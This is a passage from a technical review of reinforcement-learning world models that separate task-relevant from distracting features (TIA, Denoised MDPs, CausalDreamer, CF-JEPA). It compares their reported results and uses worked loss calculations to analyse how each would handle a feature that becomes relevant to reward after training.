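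Both objectives share the first term, which covers joint reconstruction. Each model's decoder produces a full image, and a small network combines features from both decoders into a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The final image is M times the task model's image plus (1 − M) times the distractor model's image. If the distractor model already reproduces the background, storing it in the task model too doesn't improve the reconstruction.

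The adversarial term, weighted by λ_Radv, keeps reward information out of the distractor state s⁻. At each step, a reward predictor trains for several iterations to predict the reward from s⁻, and the distractor model then trains to increase that predictor's error. The distractor model could satisfy this term by storing nothing, so the term weighted by λ_Os requires it to reconstruct the whole image by itself.

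The policy learns as in Dreamer, on imagined sequences, but the imagination runs only in the task model.

The two weights need tuning. If the distractor model takes over the whole reconstruction, the task state no longer includes the robot's body, and the policy performs about as badly as random actions. The rewards then become nearly random, so the adversarial term can't help repair the split. If the task model takes over instead, TIA becomes an ordinary Dreamer with a smaller model. This second fault would help after a relevance change, because the lamp would still be in the task state, where the policy could use it.

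### Results with distractors

Fu and colleagues built ManyWorld, a test environment where the agent moves a blue block to a red goal among similar-looking blocks. With one distracting block, TIA and Dreamer scored almost the same (246 and 243). With two, TIA stayed at 246 and Dreamer fell to 217. Dreamer's reconstructions sometimes showed the yellow distractor where the blue block should have been.

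On the DeepMind Control tasks, with driving videos in the background, TIA scored 596 on Hopper Stand against Dreamer's 184, 557 against 326 on Cheetah Run, and 625 against 520 on Walker Run. Both agents had the same total number of parameters, so TIA's task model was half the size of Dreamer's world model. But scores varied widely across the five runs of each method, and only the Hopper result was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.014, against 0.052 for Walker and 0.061 for Cheetah). Fu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the 737 background videos, most of which an agent saw only once or twice. When they cut the number to 16 on Cheetah Run, the results became much more consistent and TIA's lead was clear. Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch, which involve small objects, remained very hard for both methods.

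Fu and colleagues also tested six Atari games on which earlier world models had done badly. TIA substantially outperformed DreamerV2 overall after 100 million steps. In Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, it matched or beat DQN and Rainbow, two strong agents without world models that had trained for twice as long. But TIA had more capacity than DreamerV2 in these tests, because its task model was as large as DreamerV2's 20-million-parameter world model and its distractor model added another 12 million parameters.

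Later comparisons are less favourable. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares TIA with the newer DreamerV3 on six control tasks, with a randomly chosen driving video in each training episode. TIA was well ahead on Cheetah Run (352 against 144) and Walker Run (316 against 109), but behind on the other four, most of all on Reacher Easy (87 against 441). The rankings on single tasks are uncertain, because each method had three runs and DreamerV3's standard deviation on Reacher Easy was 472. Islam and Huber call TIA effective but object to the complexity and training cost of a second world model. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) point out that a pixel mask can't separate out the effect of a shaking camera, which moves the robot and the background together.

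### Is the distractor state really free of reward information?

Fu and colleagues checked the adversarial term by comparing three reward predictors during training. One used the task state, one used the distractor state, and the third always predicted the running average of past rewards. The task-state predictor stayed close to the lowest possible loss. The distractor-state predictor did about as badly as the running average, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the distractor features were independent of reward.

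The check doesn't fully support that conclusion. The predictor applied to the distractor state is the same one the distractor model is trained to make fail, so its failure may mean only that the information is in a form it hasn't learned to decode. For example, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) used the same kind of adversarial training to remove writers' personal attributes from a network's internal states. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, and the attribute seemed to be gone. But a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data after the network was frozen, reached 56.0%.

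Such leftovers are useful to an agent when the relevant features change. They also suggest a practical way to look for newly relevant features, by training a new reward predictor on the features the filter has set aside.

### Reading the lamp from the distractor state

Under rule A, the lamp should end up in the distractor model. That model has to reconstruct the whole image, lamp included, and the lamp's colour says nothing about the reward, so the adversarial term doesn't object. The task model could store the colour as well, but it would pay the KL charge for a feature that the other model already supplies. (A lamp of only a few pixels might be missing from both, if neither model has capacity to spare.)

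TIA's reward loss assumes a bell curve with a variance of 1 around the prediction r̂, which gives

loss = ½ ln(2π) + ½ (r − r̂)² ≈ 0.92 + ½ (r − r̂)²

Losses are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Under rule B, the always-right agent's old prediction of 1 gives an average loss of 1.17. Refitting the prediction to 0.5 lowers the loss to 1.04, the minimum without the lamp. A fresh predictor that uses the lamp's colour from the distractor state predicts every reward correctly, which lowers the loss to 0.92. If the door gave rewards at random, the fresh predictor's loss would stay at 1.04 on new trials, so the drop distinguishes a change in relevance from noise.

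Several details decide whether the test works:

- **Recent trials only.** If a fraction *f* of the stored trials date from after the change, the best predictions under green and red differ by *f*, and reading the lamp lowers the loss by *f*²/8. With only new trials, that is 0.125 nats. With a tenth of them new, it is about 0.001.
- **A fair comparison.** The running average of all past rewards stays near 1 for a long time after the change. A predictor could beat it simply by learning the new average sooner, without using any feature of the image. The right comparison is with a constant fitted to the same recent trials.
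- **Held-out trials.** The distractor state describes the whole background. If it contained 1,000 independent two-valued features, about two of them would match ten random rewards perfectly, counting matches in either direction. After 20 trials, the expected number of such coincidences falls to 0.002.
- **Both states and the action.** Suppose the right door paid only when the lamp matched the colour of a sign, with both colours random, and the sign was in the task state. The lamp alone would then say nothing about the reward, and a predictor that read only the distractor state would miss it.

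TIA already has something close to this test, because its adversarial predictor takes the distractor state as input throughout training. When rule B begins, that predictor's loss should briefly drop below that of a constant guess. But TIA has no rule for treating the drop as evidence about the task, and only removes the information that caused it from the distractor state. Fu and colleagues say TIA's closest relative is utile distinction, an older method that tests whether an ignored difference helps to predict reward.

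Under rule C, the test works only if the agent sometimes tries the left door. A predictor that takes the action into account can then lower its loss on those trials from 1.42 to 0.92.

### What further training does to the lamp

If training continues under rule B, the adversarial term starts to push the lamp's colour out of the distractor state. We can calculate the term's strength from the weights Fu and colleagues used for Reacher Easy, λ_Radv = 20,000 and λ_Os = 1. Once new trials have replaced all the old ones in storage, leaving the colour readable adds 20,000 × 0.125 = 2,500 nats per trial to the distractor model's loss.

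Reconstruction, by contrast, favours keeping the lamp's colour. If a decoder has no information about whether the lamp is pure red or pure green, its best output is the average of the two, a muddy yellow, which adds 0.25 nats of loss per lamp pixel. The distractor model has two reconstruction terms, so giving up the colour adds up to 0.5 nats per lamp pixel. Even if the lamp filled the whole 64-by-64-pixel image, this would add only 2,048 nats, so the adversarial term outweighs it.

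The adversarial term is weaker at first because the predictor's advantage grows with *f*². For a lamp of 8 by 8 pixels, worth 32 nats, the adversarial term becomes stronger when about 11% of the stored trials are new. The outcome also depends on the weights. In ManyWorld with two distractors, λ_Radv was 150 and λ_Os was 2. With those values, any lamp larger than 25 pixels could stay in the distractor state even after the buffer had filled with new trials.

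The reward loss also favours storing the colour in the task state, but only weakly. Knowing the colour improves the task model's reward prediction by 0.125 nats per trial. Storing it adds a penalty of up to 0.69 nats times β, because each new colour is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. If β is 1 and the full penalty applies, it outweighs the gain in reward prediction. Reconstruction makes up the difference. Once the distractor model has lost the colour, the task model can supply it to the joint image, which improves reconstruction by 16 nats for an 8-by-8 lamp. In this example, the adversarial term and the image error are the main reasons the lamp's colour ends up in the task state, where the policy can use it.

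For a time, the colour may be missing from both states. A fresh predictor could then recover it from the stored images but not from the latent states alone. The image error would also rise around the lamp, which doesn't happen in an ordinary world model under rule B.

If training has stopped, the lamp's colour won't move into the task model. But the distractor model's encoder still registers the colour when run on an image, so the information remains available as long as that model exists. The repair is also smaller than for a frozen DBC encoder, which would need retraining from images. TIA would need only a new reward predictor and a new policy that read both latent states.

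An agent that retreats to the left door, where the reward never varies, ends up in much the same position even if it keeps training. Once older trials have left the buffer, all the remaining rewards are the same, so neither the adversarial term nor the reward loss can separate features that predict reward from those that don't.

All of this follows from TIA's loss functions. Fu and colleagues never made a background feature affect the reward, so no measurement shows whether the lamp would move or how long it would take.

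### No way to change the split after training

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that TIA has "no mechanism to adapt what is relevant/irrelevant at test time". They did test trained agents with new backgrounds, which is an easier problem because the relevant features stay the same. They tested all the agents in the table with background videos of people walking dogs, which none of the agents had seen in training.

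| Task | Agent | Trained on driving videos: before → after | Trained on random noise: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | Dreamer | 184 → 186 | 770 → 357 |
| Hopper Stand | TIA | 596 → 629 | 745 → 355 |
| Walker Run | Dreamer | 520 → 531 | 738 → 341 |
| Walker Run | TIA | 625 → 645 | 697 → 346 |
| Cheetah Run | Dreamer | 326 → 313 | 755 → 227 |
| Cheetah Run | TIA | 557 → 557 | 734 → 310 |

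Agents trained on driving videos did as well as before. Those trained on random noise lost at least half their return, and TIA did no better than Dreamer on two of the three tasks. TIA had learned to ignore the kind of background it trained with, which gave it little protection against a different kind. Results were similar in ManyWorld. When tested with three distracting blocks, a TIA agent trained with two scored 233, but one trained with a single block scored 186, slightly below the equivalent Dreamer agent's 198. Fu and colleagues suggest training on more varied data and adding an attention mechanism that could reject unfamiliar distractors as they appear.

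Some newer methods let a person redirect the filter without retraining it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, give the encoder a short text query that names the object to track, such as a block of a certain colour. The encoder learns from pairs of images that show the same scene with and without moving look-alikes. Planning succeeded 67.8% of the time, averaged over three environments with one to eight look-alikes. When the query named the wrong object, success fell to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a random policy. The encoder can therefore keep a feature under one query and drop it under another, but someone has to know which query is right. In the lamp task, an agent with a query about the doors would do badly under rule B, and nothing would indicate that the query should name the lamp.

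Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make the reward replaceable. They note that reusing a task-dependent world model for a new task usually means training or fine-tuning its reward predictor, on new experience or on old experience relabelled with the new rewards. Their model instead predicts a few named properties of the scene, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates the reward from them with a formula that a person supplies. A person who knew about rule B could replace the formula, and the agent could plan with it or retrain its policy in imagination. This works only if the lamp's colour was among the named properties when the model was trained, and under rule A nobody would have had reason to include it.

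## Denoised MDPs: setting aside what cannot be controlled

TIA is trained to keep anything that predicts reward out of its distractor state. Wang and colleagues' Denoised MDPs (2022) drop that requirement. Like TIA, they split the latent state and give the policy only one part, but the other part can include features that affect reward, as long as the agent can't control them and they only add to or subtract from the reward. The method can therefore remove some distractors that TIA can't. After a rule change, though, a newly relevant feature can improve the model's reward predictions without ever reaching the policy.

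### Four kinds of information

Wang and colleagues classify the information in an observation by whether the agent's actions influence it and whether it affects reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The movement scares away a bird, the weather determines how much sunlight there is, and a plane crosses the sky.

The table shows which information each method passes to the policy. Denoised MDPs come in two versions, one that splits the latent state into two parts and one that splits it into three.

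| Information | Controllable | Affects reward | Dreamer | Bisimulation | Denoised MDP, two parts | Denoised MDP, three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain | Yes | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Bird | Yes | No | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Set aside |
| Weather | No | Yes | Kept | Kept | Set aside | Set aside |
| Plane | No | No | Kept | Dropped | Set aside | Set aside |

TIA keeps the curtain and the weather, and whether it removes the bird and the plane depends on how they appear in the image.

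The weather is unusual because it changes how much sunlight the person gets, yet the policy can ignore it. Opening the curtain is the best action in any weather.

Under rule A, the lamp belongs in the plane's row. Under rule B, it moves to the weather's row, because it affects the reward and the agent can't control it. But the two criteria don't capture a difference between the lamp and the weather, which is that only the lamp changes which action is best.

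### When an uncontrollable feature is safe to ignore

Wang and colleagues give two examples of uncontrollable features that an agent should not ignore. A sailor needs to know the wind because it moves the boat, and a driver needs to know the traffic lights because they change the reward for driving on. An agent can safely ignore a feature if it evolves on its own, doesn't influence anything the agent controls, and affects reward only by adding an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does.

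If the total reward for a single choice is r_x(action) + r_y(weather), the second term is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the highest r_x. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same for sequences of choices. They split the value of a state into the part that comes from the uncontrollable reward and the rest. No policy can change the first part, so any policy that is optimal for the second is optimal overall.

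In their theorem, Dietterich and colleagues subtract only the uncontrollable feature's additive reward. The feature can still influence the remaining reward and the controllable state, and the policy can still use it as an input. A Denoised MDP removes the feature itself from the policy's input, which is safe only if the feature has no such influence.

The lamp fails this test under rule B. Green raises the right door's reward by 1 and leaves the left door's unchanged, whereas an additive feature would change both by the same amount. A model that fitted all four combinations of door and colour exactly would have to put the lamp in the part that the policy uses. Wang and colleagues' guarantee that this part contains all useful information depends on fitting the true environment exactly. But a trained model fits only the experience it has collected, and it is also penalised for the information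 it stores.

### How the model divides the latent state

The two-part version has a useful state, *x*, and an uncontrollable state, *y*, each with its own dynamics and reward predictor:

next x depends on x and the action

next y depends on y alone

reward = r_x(x) + r_y(y)

The three-part version adds a state *z*, which includes the bird. This state can depend on everything but affects only its own future and the image.

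These equations alone don't filter anything, because a model could satisfy them by putting the whole observation in *x*. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the fit in which *x* contains as little information about the observations as possible. The training loss is

L = L_recon + α (KL_x + β KL_y + β KL_z)

L_recon is the error in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward. The KL terms are the same storage penalties as in TIA, one for each latent state. The weight α scales all of these penalties. The weight β, above 0 and at most 1, makes the penalties on *y* and *z* smaller relative to the penalty on *x*. With β = 0.125, a nat of information in *x* adds eight times as large a penalty as a nat in *y*. With β = 1, the penalty per nat is the same in all three, so the loss does not favor storing distractors outside *x*.

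The policy trains only on *x* and r_x, so if a feature in *y* raises or lowers the reward, the policy learns from a reward that excludes that effect.

### Results against Dreamer, TIA and DBC

RoboDesk is a simulated robot arm at a desk. Wang and colleagues added flickering lights, a shaking camera, a noisy button sensor and a large television that showed natural videos. Pressing a green button tinted the television picture green, and the reward depended partly on how green the picture was. The video itself therefore affected the reward, although the agent couldn't control it. The effect was so strong that SAC failed to learn the task, even with direct access to the robot's state, until the researchers removed the television from its reward.

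The researchers decoded each part of the latent state separately to see what it contained. The Denoised MDP's useful state tracked the arm, the button, its light and the green tint, while its other state tracked the video, the camera and the room lighting. TIA's distractor state captured nothing, so all the distractors stayed in its task state. The Denoised MDP generally earned higher returns than the other methods.

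The second set of experiments used three DeepMind Control tasks (Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy). In the noisy-sensor condition, the brightness of a patch of the background video disturbed a sensor reading that helped determine the reward. The table gives average returns over the three tasks, with five runs of each method.

| Distractors | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
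| None | 801 | 849 | 770 | 297 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 407 | 188 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 80 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 152 | 68 |

Adding the noisy sensor to the video distractor lowered TIA's average score by 146 points and the Denoised MDP's by 35. This fits the theory, since TIA cannot separate out a distractor that predicts reward. TIA also failed on Reacher Easy with a video background, where it stored the robot's position as noise and the background as signal. Some TIA runs collapsed during training, often just as the adversarial loss spiked, and Denoised MDPs have no such loss. TIA also took about one and a half times as long to train.

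The size of the advantage depends on how the policy learns. The three world-model agents in the table trained their policies by backpropagating through the model's predictions. When the researchers used SAC instead, the Denoised MDP averaged 310 with a video background and TIA averaged 318. The researchers also tuned β for each task and type of distractor, though several values usually gave good results, while they ran TIA with the settings recommended in its paper. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports higher variance and only moderate performance for Denoised MDPs in settings with distractors.

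The noisy sensor is the closest these experiments come to a feature like the lamp, because part of the background affected the reward. But that part affected the reward from the start of training, and its effect was roughly additive. Wang and colleagues note that an additive model is usually good enough unless the sensor values are too extreme. They never changed the reward rule, so what follows about rule B is inferred from the loss function.

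### Rule B for an agent that always goes right

Under rule A, the lamp's colour should end up in *y*. As calculated in the previous section, knowing the colour improves reconstruction by 0.25 nats per lamp pixel. The colour is a fair coin flip, so storing it takes at least 0.69 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.35 in *y* when α is 1 and β is 0.5. Storing the colour is worthwhile even for a two-pixel lamp, where it improves reconstruction by 0.5 nats. The penalty in *x* would be twice as large.

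When rule B begins, an agent that always goes right receives 1 under green and 0 under red. The model can keep the lamp in y and still predict these rewards perfectly by adding the old r_x, which is 1 for the right door and 0.4 for the left, to a newly learned r_y, which is 0 for green and −1 for red.

In the earlier examples, a model that couldn't use the lamp was left with a squared error of 0.25, which looked like noise. Here the error falls to 0. Nothing in the loss favours moving the lamp to *x*, however large the rewards are or how long training continues. The policy may not even register the fall in its average reward from 1 to 0.5, because *y* can account for all of it. (Training could divide the fall between r_x and r_y in other ways, since the agent's experience determines only their sum.)

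The model's explanation is wrong, but it fits everything the agent has experienced. It describes a world in which a red lamp takes 1 off the reward for either door:

| Door and lamp | Rule B | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right, green | 1 | 1 |
| Right, red | 0 | 0 |
| Left, green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Left, red | 0.4 | −0.6 |

In that world, going right would always be best, and the policy could safely ignore the lamp. The two descriptions differ only about the left door when the lamp is red, and the agent never tries that door under a red lamp.

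The rule change does affect r_y, which used to be the same for both colours and now differs by 1. Monitoring r_y for such changes could reveal, without any exploration, that the lamp had started to predict reward, but not whether it had also changed the best action. To find that out, the agent would have to go left once under red, where a reward of 0.4 rather than −0.6 would show that the lamp's effect isn't additive. Denoised MDPs include neither the monitoring nor this test.

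### The price of readmitting the lamp

Suppose instead that the agent tries both doors equally often under rule B. The model's training data then includes all four combinations of door and lamp, and no sum of a door term and a lamp term can fit them all.

| Door and lamp | Reward | Best additive prediction | Reward minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, green | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right, red | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
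| Left, green | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Left, red | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The squared error is 0.0625 in every row. In the additive fit, the right door is better than the left by 0.1 under both colours, so a policy trained on r_x goes right. Under red, going right earns 0.4 less than going left.

Moving the lamp to *x* would remove the error, because r_x could then depend on the door and the colour together. If the reward prediction has a variance of 1, the loss counts half the squared error, so the move is worth about 0.03 nats per trial. It also means paying the full price for the lamp's 0.69 nats instead of the reduced price in *y*, which adds

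α (1 − β) × 0.69 = 0.35 nats, with α = 1 and β = 0.5

Moving the lamp to the other state would add about 11 times as much to the loss as it would remove, so the loss is lower if the lamp stays where it is. Reconstruction doesn't change this, because a single decoder reads both states and the lamp is equally useful to it in either one. In TIA, by contrast, the image error helped bring the lamp into the task state.

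Larger rewards increase the gain relative to the penalty. If every reward in rule B is multiplied by *k*, the gain is *k*²/32 nats and the penalty stays the same. The next table uses the weights from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

| Experiment | α | β | Price of moving the lamp (nats) | *k* at which the move pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks, no distractors | 1 | 1 | 0 | Any |
| Control tasks, weakest filtering with distractors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.3 |
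| Control tasks, intermediate filtering | 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 4.1 |
| Control tasks, strongest filtering | 1 | 0.125 | 0.61 | 4.4 |
| RoboDesk | 2 | 0.125 | 1.21 | 6.2 |

The weight that removes distractors therefore also determines how much more relevant a feature must become before the model includes it. The penalty for keeping a coin-flip feature in *x* is the same whether or not the feature matters to the agent. A lower β keeps out more distractors, but also more features that have become relevant. Since several values of β usually work about equally well, a designer who expects the rules to change could choose the highest of them. Within the range used for the control tasks with distractors, however, this would lower the required *k* only from 4.4 to 3.3.

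The penalty also has little to do with how much reward the agent could gain. Suppose the lamp determined which door gave a reward of 1 and which gave 0. An agent that used the lamp would average 1 per trial instead of 0.5. But the best additive prediction would always be 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so moving the lamp would reduce the loss by only 0.125 nats. That is less than every nonzero penalty in the table, even though using the lamp would double the agent's reward. The loss depends on how accurate the predictions are, not on how much more reward a better policy could get.

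The gain is even smaller if the agent explores less. If it chooses the left door on a fraction *p* of trials, the gain under rule B is *p*(1 − *p*)/8 nats, which is 0.006 when *p* is 5%. With β = 0.5, rewards would have to be 7.6 times as large for the move to be worthwhile. As with TIA, old stored trials would shrink the gain further.

The penalty also depends on how often the lamp changes. For a two-valued feature, it is largest when each value is a fair coin flip, because the model can't predict the next value from memory. If the lamp switched colour only once in a hundred trials on average, each trial would bring about 0.056 nats of new information. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving the lamp would be 0.028 nats, slightly less than the benefit of 0.031 when the agent tries both doors equally. The model would then take up rule B at its original rewards. Slowly changing features, such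 as the season or the layout of a room, are therefore much easier to readmit than features that change often.

In the real method, the model predicts r_x and r_y with separate bell curves, and the variance of the total is the sum of their variances. If each has a variance of 1, the gain is half as large, about 0.016 nats for rule B.

The other detail can reverse the result. Like Dreamer, Wang and colleagues' method has an allowance that exempts the first 3 nats of KL_x from the penalty, but *y* and *z* have no allowance. In the lamp task, *x* needs to record only the chosen door, which follows from the action, so the allowance would be almost unused. Storing the lamp in *x* would add no penalty, while storing it in *y* would still add 0.35 nats. The lamp would therefore be in *x* from the start, and the policy could use it as soon as rule B began. The penalties in the table apply only once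 other information has used up the allowance, which is more likely for a robot with a moving body. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that applies the allowance to only a share β of the penalty on *x*. With β below 0.5, this variant would keep the lamp in *y* even in this small task.

### Giving the policy access to uncontrollable features

Some later methods rely on controllability even more heavily. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses recorded behaviour without reward information to split the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, then plans towards an image of the goal. It has no decoder, and the paper criticises TIA and Denoised MDPs for still using capacity on reconstruction. Because the split is learned without rewards, changing the reward can't alter it, so the lamp would stay in the uncontrollable part under any of the three rules.

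*FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which learns to defend computer networks, separates the effects of the defender's actions from ordinary users' traffic and the attacker's activity. It explicitly assumes that users affect the reward only additively. But its reward predictor takes all three latent states together as input, so it could represent an effect like the lamp's under rule B, which the sum r_x + r_y cannot.

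A model can set a feature aside without hiding it from the policy. *Iso-Dream* (2022) also models controllable and uncontrollable changes separately, but its policy can use predicted uncontrollable states when choosing an action. The designer decides whether to enable this, based on prior knowledge of the environment.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, sort features by controllability and relevance to reward, as Wang and colleagues do. But they reject the conclusion that a policy needs only controllable features, and their method, IFactor, gives the policy everything that affects reward. They argue that a driver can't control the weather or the surrounding cars but has to adapt to both.

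Liu and colleagues tested this on RoboDesk by training new policies on different parts of IFactor's latent state. The policy given all the reward-relevant features did best, and the one given only the controllable ones did worse. This result provides little evidence about features like the lamp, because IFactor counts a feature as controllable only if an action affects it within one step. In their pole-balancing test, the cart's position was controllable but the pole's angle was not, since a push on the cart affects the pole one step later. A policy limited to controllable features in this sense can therefore lack information about things it does influence.

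IFactor as a whole matched Denoised MDPs on RoboDesk and scored higher in all 12 combinations of control task and distractors. The largest gap was on Reacher Easy with a shaking camera (736 against 213).

The two methods also differ for an agent that always goes right under rule B. IFactor has no separate additive term for uncontrollable features, so the lamp can improve its reward prediction only if it is stored in a state that the policy reads. Storing it there improves the prediction by 0.125 nats, half the variance of the right door's reward, but adds a penalty of 0.52 nats with the weights that Liu and colleagues used for video backgrounds. IFactor would therefore also leave the lamp out of that state at first, but would include it if the rewards were just over twice as large. A Denoised MDP would not include it, however large the rewards, until the agent tried the other door.

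## CausalDreamer: sorting features and keeping them all

A Denoised MDP can store the lamp's colour without passing it to the policy. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts features by the same two criteria, controllability and relevance to reward, but its planner can read every feature. It adds this sorting to a large pretrained world model. After a rule change, such an agent may need only a new reward predictor, as long as its encoder already recorded the newly relevant feature.

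### How the sorting works

The starting point is a 350-million-parameter world model from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), trained on video from 200 simulated control tasks. Its encoder, a video tokenizer, compresses each frame into 4,096 numbers. The tokenizer learns by filling in hidden patches of the image, without information about actions or rewards. A dynamics model then predicts the numbers for the next frame from earlier frames and actions.

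Jha and colleagues froze the tokenizer and trained four networks on top of it. Each network takes all 4,096 numbers as input and produces a group of 1,024. The four groups correspond to the curtain, the weather, the bird and the plane in Wang and colleagues' example.

| Group | Network receives the action | Sorting predictor reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | No | Yes |
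| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | Yes | No |
| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | No | No |

The training loss has two terms:

loss = (error in reconstructing the tokenizer's output from all four groups) + 0.1 × (error in predicting the reward from the two reward-relevant groups)

The four groups together have to reproduce the tokenizer's output, so a feature can move between groups, but losing it altogether adds to the loss. The reward term encourages the two relevant groups to encode information about reward, but nothing discourages the other two from encoding it as well. Jha and colleagues did not check whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

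They then froze the four networks and fine-tuned the dynamics model to predict the groups instead of the tokenizer's output. The groups are less strictly separated at this stage, because the dynamics model can use the action when it predicts any group, and it has its own reward head, an output that estimates the next eight rewards from all four groups. The planner uses these estimates to choose actions. It samples 256 action sequences, simulates 32 steps of each, keeps the 32 sequences with the highest predicted reward and samples again around them, for four rounds in all. The restricted reward predictor therefore sorts the features during training but is not used to choose the agent's actions.

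### Results on familiar, altered and new tasks

Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes of each task and scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1.

| Tasks | Base model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in the new environments. On the familiar tasks, a control model that received the same extra training without the sorting scored 0.167 (over 10 episodes per task), so extra training alone doesn't explain CausalDreamer's lead. But most of that lead comes from one task, Finger Turn Easy, and without it the averages would be 0.195 and 0.187. Jha and colleagues did no significance tests.

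Each altered task changed one thing. CausalDreamer did better on the two with new background colours (0.175 against 0.088, and 0.316 against 0.087) and on one where the robot had to push a banana instead of a cube (0.222 against 0.005). It did worse on all three with a new maze layout, by 0.02 to 0.12. The altered tasks have no control scores, so extra training could account for part of the gain on them.

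None of these alterations made an ignored feature matter. The new backgrounds were as irrelevant as the old ones, the banana took over the cube's role, and the maze walls mattered before and after the change. A test of a change in relevance would have to make the reward depend on the background, for example by rewarding the agent for catching a ball only when one of two backgrounds is shown.

Another experiment measured how well the groups separate. Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes of two tasks twice, with identical movements and rewards but different backgrounds. About 79% of the resulting change in one task, and 74% in the other, fell in the two reward-irrelevant groups. In the corresponding half of the tokenizer's output, the shares were 44% and 46%. So the sorting works, but it leaves a fifth to a quarter of the background change in the reward-relevant groups. This remainder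 could help an agent after a relevance change, because a small but consistent difference is enough to tell a red lamp from a green one. The experiment doesn't show whether features that do affect reward stay out of the irrelevant groups.

### CF-JEPA: planning with the controllable part alone

*CF-JEPA* also sorts features, but its planner uses only the controllable ones. Its encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, 128 for what the agent can control and 64 for everything else. Training combines four losses:

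- **Prediction.** The model predicts the next controllable part from the current one and the action, and the next uncontrollable part from the current one alone.
- **Inverse dynamics.** A small network has to work out which action the agent took from two consecutive controllable parts.
- **Adversarial.** A second network tries to do the same from the uncontrollable parts, and the encoder trains to make it fail.
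- **Spread.** A further term pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution, so that they don't all collapse to one point.

None of the four uses reward. The planner looks for actions that bring the 128 controllable numbers close to those of the goal image.

The researchers tested CF-JEPA with coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image. They compared it with LeWM, the model it builds on, and with the model trained using inverse dynamics in *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026). Both comparison models plan with their whole latent state. On Reacher, with two rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded 48% of the time, the sensorimotor model 10% and LeWM 7%. On PushT, a block-pushing task, with 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and the sensorimotor model 27%. But on clean images, LeWM beat CF-JEPA by 86% to 61% on Reacher and 96% to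 78% on PushT. The three models also differ in their training losses, so these results don't isolate the effect of leaving the uncontrollable part out of planning.

One result suggests a risk in hiding the uncontrollable part from the planner. CF-JEPA did better on PushT with two rectangles (87%) than on clean images (78%). The researchers suspect that the spread term forces the encoder to put something in the uncontrollable part, so useful information ends up there in a clean PushT scene, where nothing is uncontrollable. As evidence, they could read the block's position and angle from the controllable part more accurately after training with rectangles (R² rose by 0.10 and 0.07). CausalDreamer's planner could still use information misplaced this way, while CF-JEPA's planner has no access to it.

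Ivashkov and colleagues' own model goes further, because it has no separate place for uncontrollable features. They trained it on images with one dot that the agent moved and another that moved randomly. The latent state varied almost entirely along two directions, just enough to represent the controlled dot's position. The same training would probably remove the lamp from the latent state.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, measured how such a loss can affect later learning. In their game, the agent uses a paddle to catch falling fruit, which it can't control. They trained encoders without reward on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained new agents on top of them to catch the fruit. With an encoder trained by inverse dynamics, the agents learned more slowly and ended with lower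 returns, and a decoder could recover the fruit's position only with large errors. Random coloured circles in the background widened the gap. This is close to a relevance change, since the fruit begins to matter only after the encoder has stopped learning, but the agent had not learned to ignore the fruit under an earlier task.

Training the encoder to predict the reward as well wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Rakelly and colleagues proved that two states can give the same immediate reward but require different actions, so an encoder can merge them and still satisfy both objectives. CausalDreamer's sorting predictor also uses only the immediate reward, so it could classify the walls of a maze as irrelevant even though they determine which route works.

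### What each model would need to use the lamp

Under rule A, CausalDreamer would place the lamp mostly in the uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant group. When rule B begins, an engineer could collect new trials and retrain only the reward head. If the trials cover both doors, the head can learn the new payoffs, and the planner would then reach the best possible average of 0.7. The planner has no stored policy to relearn, and the head isn't penalized for using the lamp, whereas a Denoised MDP's useful state is.

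If the agent always goes right, the new trials don't show what reward the left door gives under red, just as with the Denoised MDP. Retraining on such trials would accomplish nothing under rule C.

CF-JEPA has no reward predictor, and no single goal image can express rule B. Someone would have to look at the lamp and supply a picture of the left or right door, depending on what it shows. An engineer could add a reward predictor, but if it read only the controllable part, it would again be unable to get its squared error below 0.25. It would have to read the uncontrollable part too, much like a predictor that reads TIA's distractor state.

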